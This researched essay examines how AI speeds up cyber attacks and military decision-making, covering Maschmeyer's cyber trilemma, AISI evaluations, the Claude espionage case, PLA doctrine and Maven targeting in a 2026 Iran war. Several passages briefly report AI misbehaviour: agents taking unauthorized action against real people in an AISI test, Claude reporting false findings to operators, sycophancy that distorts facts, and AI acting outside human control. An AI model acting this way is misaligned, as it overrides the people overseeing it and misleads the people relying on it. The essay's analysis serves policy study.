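*The Subversive Trilemma*, Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 study of Russian operations against Ukraine, describes the 2017 attack with NotPetya, a program built to destroy data. Sandworm, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence, hid the program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The update went out on June 22, and Sandworm triggered the attack on June 27. The data loss was permanent, and the attack disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached organizations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company.

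Of all the cyber attacks in Maschmeyer's study, only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power. It lowered Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5 percent, or roughly two days' worth. Ukraine still moved closer to the European Union, which Russia had been trying to prevent, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

Security companies track how long attackers take to start using a flaw, counting from the day the vendor releases a fix. The average was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean that, on average, attacks began before the vendor released a fix.

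The average exaggerates how far ahead attackers usually are. If attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the fix and a tenth 88 days before it, the average is also minus 7 days. AI isn't the main explanation for the trend. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm behind these figures, still blames the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 on ordinary human and organizational failures.

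AI's effect is clearer for flaws that already have a fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies the "patch gap", the period when a fix is public but many machines don't have it yet. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of companies and developers in April 2026, produced 16 working attacks on Firefox and Windows within hours, according to SecurityWeek. Developing such attacks has historically taken days or weeks. It is only one step in a real campaign, since an attacker also has to find targets.

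Defenders are much slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports on a survey of how 13,000 organizations handled flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers. The median time to fully fix one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43, and organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent the year before. These figures predate the recent surge in AI-assisted research into flaws.

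Suppose a skilled person needs three weeks to turn a published fix into an attack, and the victim installs the fix after 43 days. The attacker then has 22 days to use the attack. An AI that needs only a few hours would give the attacker nearly all 43 days, about twice as long. A later AI that needs only a few seconds would add almost nothing, because the attacker's time would already depend almost entirely on how long the victim takes to install the fix.

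The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out longer attacks on their own. One test simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on industrial controls, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

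Those later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also measures the length of shorter cyber tasks that models can do reliably, based on how long the tasks would take a human. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

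AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can take over a small, weakly protected network once inside, but not how well it would do against a rival AI company that is watching for intruders.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The group succeeded against only a handful of its targets.

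People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operators for two to ten minutes. In another, where Claude searched a stolen database, it worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes.

The people barely slowed the attack. With four hours of AI work and ten minutes of human review, removing the review would save only 4 percent of the time. But if the AI became ten times faster, its work would take 24 minutes and the same review would take up nearly 30 percent of the total. Amdahl's law predicts this growing share, which adds pressure to remove the review.

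Claude also slowed the operators down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The defense was slow too, as Anthropic needed ten days to map the whole operation, though it banned accounts as it found them. The successful thefts can't be undone, but nothing suggests that they were decisive.

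### Why skeptics expect little from cyber attacks

Maschmeyer argues that hacking resembles older forms of subversion, such as planting a spy in a ministry. Both depend on secretly using a system that somebody else designed and controls. The attacker has to study the system and stay hidden, and usually fails if the victim finds out too early.

He concludes that attackers face a "trilemma" between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity is how badly each victim suffers and how many victims there are. Control means making the system do what the attacker wants, and nothing else. A hurried attacker learns less about the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker that hits more machines is easier to discover. Trying to avoid accidents takes more time and usually means attacking fewer targets.

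Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop. A security firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010 because it had spread far beyond the plant it was meant for, apparently by accident. Maschmeyer's main evidence, however, is the series of five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How long the effect lasted |
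|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Up to 20 hours |
| First power grid attack, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off power to 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Second power grid attack, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off power in part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data lost permanently |
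| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted about 200 targets in several countries | Temporary |

The second grid attack could in theory have damaged equipment permanently. But Sandworm made a basic error in its commands, and the grid's staff had learned from the first attack to switch quickly to manual control. The second attack took 31 months of work, including the 19 spent on the first, but the extra year produced a shorter blackout. With NotPetya, Sandworm moved faster and hit far more machines but lost control of the spread. It tried to regain control with BadRabbit, which took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and achieved very little.

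These cases fit the theory well, but there are only five of them, all from one conflict. The fit also depends on what the attackers wanted. Maschmeyer cites technical evidence that Sandworm underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, and he counts this as a loss of control. Others have interpreted the attack as a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine. If they are right, the damage to foreign companies was part of the plan, and NotPetya comes much closer to being fast, intense and controlled at once.

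### Whether AI loosens the trilemma

AI should help most with speed. In the first grid attack, Sandworm spent 14 months learning how to operate the power companies' equipment, and an AI might need far less time. It can't speed up everything, because an intruder may have to wait for a victim to make a mistake or install an update.

Some delays come from the attacker's own organization. An article in War on the Rocks argues that operations by US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, take weeks or months when they could help within hours. It attributes the delay to a structure the command inherited from an intelligence agency that valued patience. An AI company, or an AI acting for itself, wouldn't have that structure.

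AI can also raise the intensity of an attack by running many break-ins at once, as Claude did in the spying campaign. But each additional victim might notice the attack, and defenders can use AI to look for intruders.

AI's effect on control is the hardest to predict. Maschmeyer suggests that AI could help attackers map networks and direct an attack that has spread widely. But the attacker would then have to control the AI as well as the attack. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI found AI agents taking sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

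Maschmeyer expects the trilemma to survive AI. He may be right, but that offers little comfort, because the trilemma only compares the options open to one attacker at one level of skill. AI could improve every option, and the attacker would still have to choose between them. If AI made preparation ten times faster, the 31 months spent preparing the second grid attack would shrink to about three.

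This weakens Maschmeyer's (2022) argument that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. Maschmeyer was replying to Healey (2022), who thought the theory too pessimistic about what such operations can achieve. An operation that takes two and a half years is useless in a crisis, but one that takes three months could be finished while a rival is still training its next model.

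### Months of preparation, minutes of attack

Sandworm sent its first emails to staff at the Ukrainian power companies in May 2014. At 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, its operators began switching off about thirty substations. Customers experienced only the sudden outage, not the months of preparation before it.

A cyber attack can take months by Maschmeyer's measure and still give its victim no time to respond once it becomes visible. If the attacker already has a hidden way into the victim's network when a crisis begins, the slow work is done and no longer delays the attack.

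Unlike a missile, an attacker's access can disappear if the victim happens to change its software. Days before the NotPetya attack, the accounting firm sent its customers an update without the backdoor, which Sandworm seems not to have expected. An attacker that has spent months getting in may therefore feel pressure to strike before it loses access.

Kutscher reports both fast and slow attacks in Mandiant's investigations. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median handover time fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Spies stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, and one of their tools has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may have deleted the evidence of how it got in.

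People can in principle detect a cyber attack while the intruders are still preparing it, which gives them much longer to intervene than the final disruption takes. The Ukrainian power companies all discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it. An AI that watched for intruders around the clock would help, but only if it had permission to disconnect them or people took its warnings seriously.

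### Whether defenders can fix flaws in time

An AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to check a test version of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

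Fixing the world's software is much slower than finding its flaws. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected companies could use Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and fix them.

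Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects but knew of fixes for only 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, according to Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in*. Such an average can include only flaws that have already been fixed, so it may understate how long fixes take. Some of the projects' maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

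In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few of the flaws had fixes, criticized Anthropic for withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In AISI's tests, which were independent of Anthropic, Mythos did lead at carrying out a long simulated attack, completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But finding flaws is a different skill, and GPT-5.5 soon finished the same attack, so any lead was brief.

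The backlog of unfixed flaws is dangerous in a rivalry between AI systems, even if Anthropic meant only to help. A company that finds flaws faster than the world can fix them accumulates a list of ways into other people's computers. The company may never use the list, but an intruder or the company's own AI could steal it.

Operators still have to install a finished fix on the machines that need it. A hospital can't restart a ventilator while a patient is using it, and a power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Both also have reason to test an update first, because a bad one could do as much harm as an attack. Suppose a plant shuts down for maintenance every six months. A new fix would wait three months on average, so an AI that writes it in an hour instead of two weeks would cut the total delay from about fifteen weeks to thirteen.

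Owners of old equipment need ways to keep it running during an attack. In Ukraine the best protection was the manual controls in Soviet-era power stations, which worked even if nobody had found the flaw the attackers used.

Defenders with early access to the best models get a head start. AISI found in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, had cyber abilities similar to those of the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The same lag would give defenders using Mythos Preview, announced in April, a head start until sometime between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match that model. A few months may be enough to secure a web browser, which updates itself, but not the computer systems in a country's hospitals.

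### What a decisive cyber attack would have to do

A cyber attack can settle a conflict on its own only if it causes a loss the victim can't repair. AI companies may be more exposed than countries, because a trained model is data on computers, and an attacker could try to delete every copy, including the backups. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups, which lock up a business's data and demand payment, now deliberately destroy the systems the business would use to recover.

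Deleting a model, unlike bombing its data center, leaves the owner's chips intact, so the owner could train a replacement within months. If it had kept an offline copy, it could restore the model within days.

A cyber attack that delays the runner-up by a few months could still give the leader time to defeat it by other means. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example with a 15-day lag, the runner-up almost always survives, because its lag and defense time total 18 days and the leader's attack takes 30. If a cyber attack sets the runner-up back another 90 days, the total rises to 108 days, which gives the leader more than enough time to complete its attack.

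The leader might follow up with physical action, such as seizing the rival's data centers, or with another cyber attack. Repeated cyber attacks could in theory keep a rival from ever recovering. But each one reveals something about how the attacker gets in, and the victim can disconnect its most important machines while it rebuilds.

A single operation that was fast, intense and well controlled would count against Maschmeyer's theory by his own test. But it wouldn't show that cyber attacks can be decisive, because the victim might recover within a week. AISI's planned tests against active defenders won't show this either, because they measure whether an AI can break into a system without measuring whether the owner recovers.

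The clearest evidence that cyber attacks alone can settle a conflict would come from a major AI company or country that had offline backups and manual controls, lost no equipment to physical attack, and still hadn't regained its position a year after a cyber attack. The skeptics would be right that cyber attacks alone aren't decisive if a leading cyber power used its best AI against an equal in a serious conflict and the victim's power grid, banks and AI models were working again within weeks, even if every attack had taken only minutes.

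## Military doctrines that aim to decide faster than the enemy

Military officers tried to decide faster than their enemies long before AI. The modern version of this idea, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. A pilot sees another plane, works out what it is about to do, picks a maneuver and flies it. By then the other plane has moved, so the pilot has to look again.

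Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster gains time and also confuses its enemy. The slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists, and each failed response leaves it more confused. Military thinkers soon applied the idea to whole armies. *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), by the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain, quotes a eulogy in which the head of the US Marine Corps called Boyd an architect of victory in the 1991 Gulf War.

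The value of speed depends on how quickly the enemy moves. Suppose a rocket launcher fires and drives off 20 minutes later. An army that takes 30 minutes to find and hit it will strike an empty field, while one that takes 10 minutes will destroy it. Cutting the time from 10 minutes to one gains much less until the launcher's crew learns to leave sooner.

### Hyperwar

In 2017 Husain and John Allen, a retired Marine general, published the article "On Hyperwar", which gave an existing word a new meaning, war that machines wage with AI. Husain told the news site Fifth Domain that AI would "shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness", leaving people no time to act in most parts of the fighting. Commanders would still set the goals, but machines could do much of the rest.

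Allen and Husain expected AI to remove the limit on how many forces a headquarters can direct, let those forces act together and change missions instantly, and simplify supply. Husain added that training would matter less, because good pilots take years and a lot of money to train, whereas an algorithm can practice in simulation. An old fighter with no cockpit might beat a newer one, because it could make turns that a human body couldn't stand.

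In his 2021 article, Husain describes war as many small decision cycles running inside larger ones. He imagines an AI that divides the battlefield into a grid and compares the two sides' strength in every square over a given period. A hypersonic missile adds to a side's strength in far more squares than a tank. The AI then looks for the plan that does the most damage to the enemy while moving its own forces as little as possible. No commander could follow thousands of these calculations as they changed.

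Husain's evidence is weaker than the theory. He notes that he and Allen imagined drones attacking oil installations two years before drones hit a Saudi plant at Abqaiq. But an oil plant doesn't move, so an attacker can take weeks to plan the raid. The attack is good evidence for the value of cheap long-range weapons, but not much evidence for the value of fast decisions. A better example is a 2020 competition in which AI programs beat human F-16 pilots in simulated dogfights, though Husain acknowledges a dispute about whether the rules were fair. He also founded a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

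Husain said in the Fifth Domain interview that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that firing a weapon may still require a person for the foreseeable future, especially in smaller conflicts. He said that giving up too much human control too soon would make the machines unsafe and hard to understand, but keeping too much would mean losing to a faster enemy. He listed finding this balance among the factors most likely to decide who wins.

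### Intelligentized warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernization into three stages. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, explain that mechanization provides modern weapons and "informatization" links them and collects their data. "Intelligentization" then uses AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate the weapons.

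Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between "systems of systems", meaning networks of sensors, command posts, depots and weapons. They aim to hit the parts the enemy's network depends on, so that its forces can no longer coordinate even if most of its ships and tanks survive. In Boyd's terms, this attacks the enemy's decision cycle, which may be easier than speeding up one's own.

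The American analyst Elsa Kania introduced many English-speaking readers to this thinking in a 2017 report, *Battlefield Singularity*. The title refers to the point at which some Chinese writers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow.

Recent Chinese writing gives people a larger role. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026), an essay on how AI changes military thinking, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng write that a commander's judgment gets worse when there is more information than the brain can handle. Algorithms can combine data from radio signals and computer networks in seconds or even milliseconds. Zhang and Meng would have people make the judgments, using measurements made by machines. They also want commanders to choose a plan that is good enough in the time available rather than search for the best one, which keeps changing during a battle.

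Zhang and Meng also expect soldiers, drones and command posts to share what they know, so that the surviving units can carry on if the enemy destroys a headquarters. This is a sensible defense against an attack on the network, but it could make a war harder to stop, because a ceasefire order would have to reach units that can fight without hearing from headquarters. Destroying the enemy's command posts creates a similar problem, because it may kill the people who could agree to a ceasefire.

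The essay appeared in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for statements that human commanders have the final say over AI. The number of articles containing one rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles about AI rose 2.6-fold.

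These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints only what the military authorizes. As Lim points out, they show an institution's commitment to a position, not what its officers privately believe. President Xi Jinping has lost five of the six members he appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim interprets the purges as a sign that Xi doesn't trust his commanders, and thinks this gives him a reason to prefer machines. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) adds that China uses AI to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience. Both motives could lead the PLA to rely on AI for decisions that aren't urgent.

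### How far practice has come

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with ties to the PLA. The most common subject was the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. In one proposal, commanders issue a list of targets instead of assigning each one to a particular unit in advance. Software then gives each target to whichever weapon is best placed to hit it, rather like a ride-hailing app assigning drivers to passengers.

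Chinese researchers have worked on almost every link in the chain, including recognizing radar jamming, tracking ships and guessing what an enemy drone intends to do. Connecting the links is harder because information from ships, aircraft and satellites often sits in separate systems, and moving it between them takes bandwidth that an enemy will try to jam. Contributors to the journals also acknowledge a shortage of data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. Some worry about hidden backdoors and about "information cocoons", in which software keeps showing people what they already believe.

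Wang and colleagues think AI is better suited to observing and orienting than to deciding and acting, because existing systems lack reliable models of how the world works. They were describing the AI of late 2025, and AI systems have improved considerably since then, so this limit may already be less severe. Communications can still be jammed however good the AI is, though a drone that can decide more for itself needs to send less data.

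Some of the difficulty comes from how forces are organized, not from AI. The PLA still has gaps in joint operations, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, and PLA Daily has called for standard manuals that settle who is responsible for what. If two services haven't agreed who may give orders to whom, a strike that software recommends in a second can still be delayed until they do.

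It is hard to tell how much of this China has put into use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, including some for AI to be used in command and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether the technology works. Wang and colleagues cite a Chinese television report from January 2026 in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones in a test. But NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-run battlefield command as a distant goal.

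The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also stresses speed, though mostly in adopting AI. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. One of its projects is developing AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. An analyst quoted in C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) expects the PLA to learn from how the United States and Israel have used AI to pick targets in the Iran war.

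### The simulated beach landing

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that a Chinese command AI had made decisions 43 percent faster than human commanders. The figure comes from a paper by Bo Huang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, published in March in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*.

CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a simulated landing on a defended beach involving five military experts, who had an average of 12 years' service and experience in amphibious warfare research. The system used large language models to sort incoming reports, point out the main dangers and identify what the commander still didn't know. With its help, the command team acted 43 percent faster "than before". The system recalled important data with over 90 percent accuracy while the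 simulated enemy jammed communications.

By that description, the test measured how much a tool sped up a team of people. The article's headline instead describes a contest between the AI and commanders, as does The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which cites the South China Morning Post. But The Defense Post also calls the system an aid to commanders. An army that uses such a tool still has people in the decision cycle, so the result is much weaker evidence for hyperwar than the headlines imply.

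The South China Morning Post's coverage of this journal has been disputed before. In January 2024 it reported on another paper in *Command Control & Simulation* and linked the Chinese company Baidu to military AI. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the paper described no military AI and no experiment with Baidu's model.

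Even if the 43 percent figure is accurate, it is ambiguous. A decision that used to take 100 minutes might now take 57, or it might take 70 because the team works at 1.43 times its old speed. A faster decision also doesn't make the landing much faster. If a team takes an hour to decide and its troops take three hours to get into position, the larger reduction would cut the total from four hours to about three hours and 34 minutes. With only five experts, the result might also depend heavily on who took part, and neither speed nor recall measures whether the team chose well.

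The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes an AI that researchers gave supreme command over all branches of the PLA, but only in computer-simulated war games. In real life, the Communist Party reserves that authority for the Central Military Commission.

### Speed against judgment

Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the cycle, because experience, training and culture shape what people notice and which options occur to them. Stanislav Petrov was relying on orientation when he decided that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Speed alone is therefore not enough to win wars, because a commander who has misunderstood the situation will make more mistakes by going through the cycle faster.

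AI could make orientation worse even as it speeds everything up. PLA Daily has described AI sycophancy, in which a model changes the facts to suit its user's biases, as a severe threat (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an essay on uncertainty in command, warns that AI has hidden war's uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. A commander who can see that the information is incomplete may wait or send out a scout, but may not realize that there is anything to check when the screen shows a tidy map.

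The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a related argument in 2022. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from data. They distinguish this from judgment, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth. When predictions get easier, armies make more of them, and each may call for judgment. Software can estimate a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but somebody still has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of hitting a bus is acceptable. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an enemy has good reason to corrupt the data and create confusing situations.

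If an officer needs five minutes to consider each target, 1,000 possible targets take about 83 hours of work. To keep up, an army can assign more officers, write rules in advance or stop checking targets properly. Competition favors the last two because additional officers take the longest to obtain.

Movement, fuel and terrain also limit what a fast decision can achieve. Wang and colleagues cite researchers at a PLA logistics university who call the speed of supply a critical bottleneck for rapid, large-scale strikes. The researchers suggest that humanoid robots could carry 3D printers onto the battlefield to make spare parts, but concede that power supply, control of the robots' movements and unreliable algorithms are still obstacles.

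Better and earlier decisions can partly make up for slow movement. A better plan may need less movement, which is why Husain's imaginary AI tries to keep its forces where they are. An earlier decision gives slow forces a head start. Zhang and Meng expect AI to predict an enemy's next move and give warning. If that warning lets a brigade set out for a bridge four hours sooner, it arrives four hours sooner at the same speed. But if the prediction is wrong, the brigade may go to the wrong bridge and have to drive back.

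Their answer on judgment is less convincing. Husain would have commanders state their intent beforehand, and Zhang and Meng would let AI do the routine work so that people have more time to think. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (December 2026) likewise reserves value judgments and final responsibility for humans. But advance instructions cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, and the time AI saves helps a commander only if the army doesn't use it to attack more targets.

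Most worryingly, Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese publications paid little attention to the risk that AI might escalate a conflict or act outside human control. The PLA may well discuss these dangers in private. But if its planners haven't thought about them, they are preparing to act faster in a crisis without having considered how the other side will interpret their speed.

### Fights that already run at machine speed

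A missile that appears 25 kilometers from a warship, flying at the speed of sound, will arrive in about 73 seconds. The crew therefore has to make the important decision, whether to switch its missile defenses to automatic, before the missile appears.

This works because the task is unusually simple. The interceptors are already loaded, and the target is flying toward the ship on a path that few friendly aircraft would take. The goal is also clear, since nobody has to weigh the military value of an incoming missile against the harm of destroying it. Wang and colleagues accept that existing AI suits this kind of targeting decision. Mistakes can still kill people, as when the American system shot down a British plane in 2003.

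Attack is harder to automate safely. A truck might be carrying rockets or vegetables, and the enemy can disguise one as the other. The attacker also usually has more time to decide than a crew whose ship could be sunk in 73 seconds. The case for removing the human is therefore weakest in attack, where human judgment is most useful.

Drone swarms could make fast automated fighting much more common. Wang and colleagues think the PLA expects battles between swarms to become a standard part of war, with each swarm choosing targets and dividing tasks among its drones without constant human supervision. If defenders respond with automated weapons of their own, such a battle might be over in minutes, and it could sink an aircraft carrier that takes years to replace. But each side can fight at that speed only until it uses up the drones and interceptors it has within range, and then it has to wait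 for more.

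## Fast targeting and slow resupply in the 2026 Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American campaign used AI software that proposed strikes in minutes and missiles that take years to replace, so it provides data on a question that people usually discuss through hypothetical scenarios. The most intense phase lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June intended to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that by early December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, at a lower intensity than at first.

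The war is much better evidence about supply than about escalation. Only one side had AI targeting on a large scale, so the war can't show how two such systems would react to each other, or whether a defender with comparable AI would have hidden its launchers in time. But each missile fired reduces the stockpile whether a person or an AI chose the target, and a factory's output doesn't depend on whether the enemy has AI.

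### What the Maven system did

Maven Smart System is targeting software that the company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to find objects of interest in drone video, because the armed forces recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the software in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

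AI models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. An officer selects a target, compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. A language model answers questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. During the opening campaign, that model was Anthropic's Claude.

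American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. An official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a further fivefold increase in speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the same book for a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, but that seems to be the number the system can process, whereas the 1,000 were hit.

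The tenfold claim is also hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the Iran campaign only "more than doubled" the invasion's opening tempo. One explanation is that a large enough staff can do much of what Maven does. In 2003 a cell of more than 2,000 people handled urgent targets. Maven's best-documented gain is in staffing rather than speed, since about 20 people using it matched that cell's performance in exercises in 2023 and 2024.

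Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. By Amdahl's law, software that made the gathering instant would make them about 33 times faster. The tenfold and fivefold gains multiply to a 50-fold gain, which would also require faster analysis or less of it. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the largest claims for Maven depend on speeding up human judgment as well as data gathering.

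### Why the pace fell after the first day

According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the first day's strikes came from a long-standing target list kept by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The record therefore partly measures how fast American forces could work through targets people had identified before the war. Israel struck over 750 more targets on the same day.

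The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving scarce long-range missiles. It picked up between days 7 and 10, when American planes could fly over much of Iran and drop cheaper bombs, and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and as the original target list ran out, staff had to find new targets, confirm what they were and plan the attacks. Maven can speed up some of that work, but it can only find targets that a sensor has recorded.

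The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. If Maven really can process 5,000 targets a day, it could have handled them all in less than three days. Doubling Maven's speed would have done little to shorten the campaign, which depended on planes, crews and bombs.

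### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

The fullest account of AI's role in the Minab strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labeled the site an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, and Maven recommended it as one of that day's targets. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the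 site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* has the opposite emphasis in its headline, but its account is compatible. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with outdated records had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new images with old ones. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October, almost eight months after the strike.

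The mistake in the records was older than the war, so a slower process could have led to the same strike. But Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, which left people less time to notice a problem. Extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the site again. Some targeting experts suggest automating part of that check by comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Such a check might have saved the school without slowing the campaign much.

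### How quickly the missiles ran down

In FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines counted 5,197 munitions that the United States, Israel and their partners used in the first 96 hours of the war. Of the 35 types it tracked, 21 remained plentiful and 14, mainly interceptors and long-range missiles, were under severe strain. The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, reported in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, is consistent with this count because one strike can use several munitions and the count includes interceptors, which aren't used to strike Iran.

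The Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships and submarines fire at targets on land, shows how different the two speeds are. By the Payne Institute's count, the navy fired 375 in four days, or about 94 a day. The institute estimates that the American stock would last 34 days at that rate, which implies roughly 3,200 missiles. With production at 85 a year, replacing the first four days' use would take

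375 / 85 ≈ 4.4 years,

or 53 months. Each day of firing at the opening rate used up about 13 months of production.

The 34-day figure is too high, because most of those missiles were far from Iran and ships can't reload Tomahawks at sea. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* cites a report that the navy had fired more than 1,000 by the ceasefire, and estimates that this could be nearly all the Tomahawks available in the region. At the opening rate, 1,000 would have lasted about 11 days. They lasted 39 days because the navy slowed to an average of about 18 a day after the first four days.

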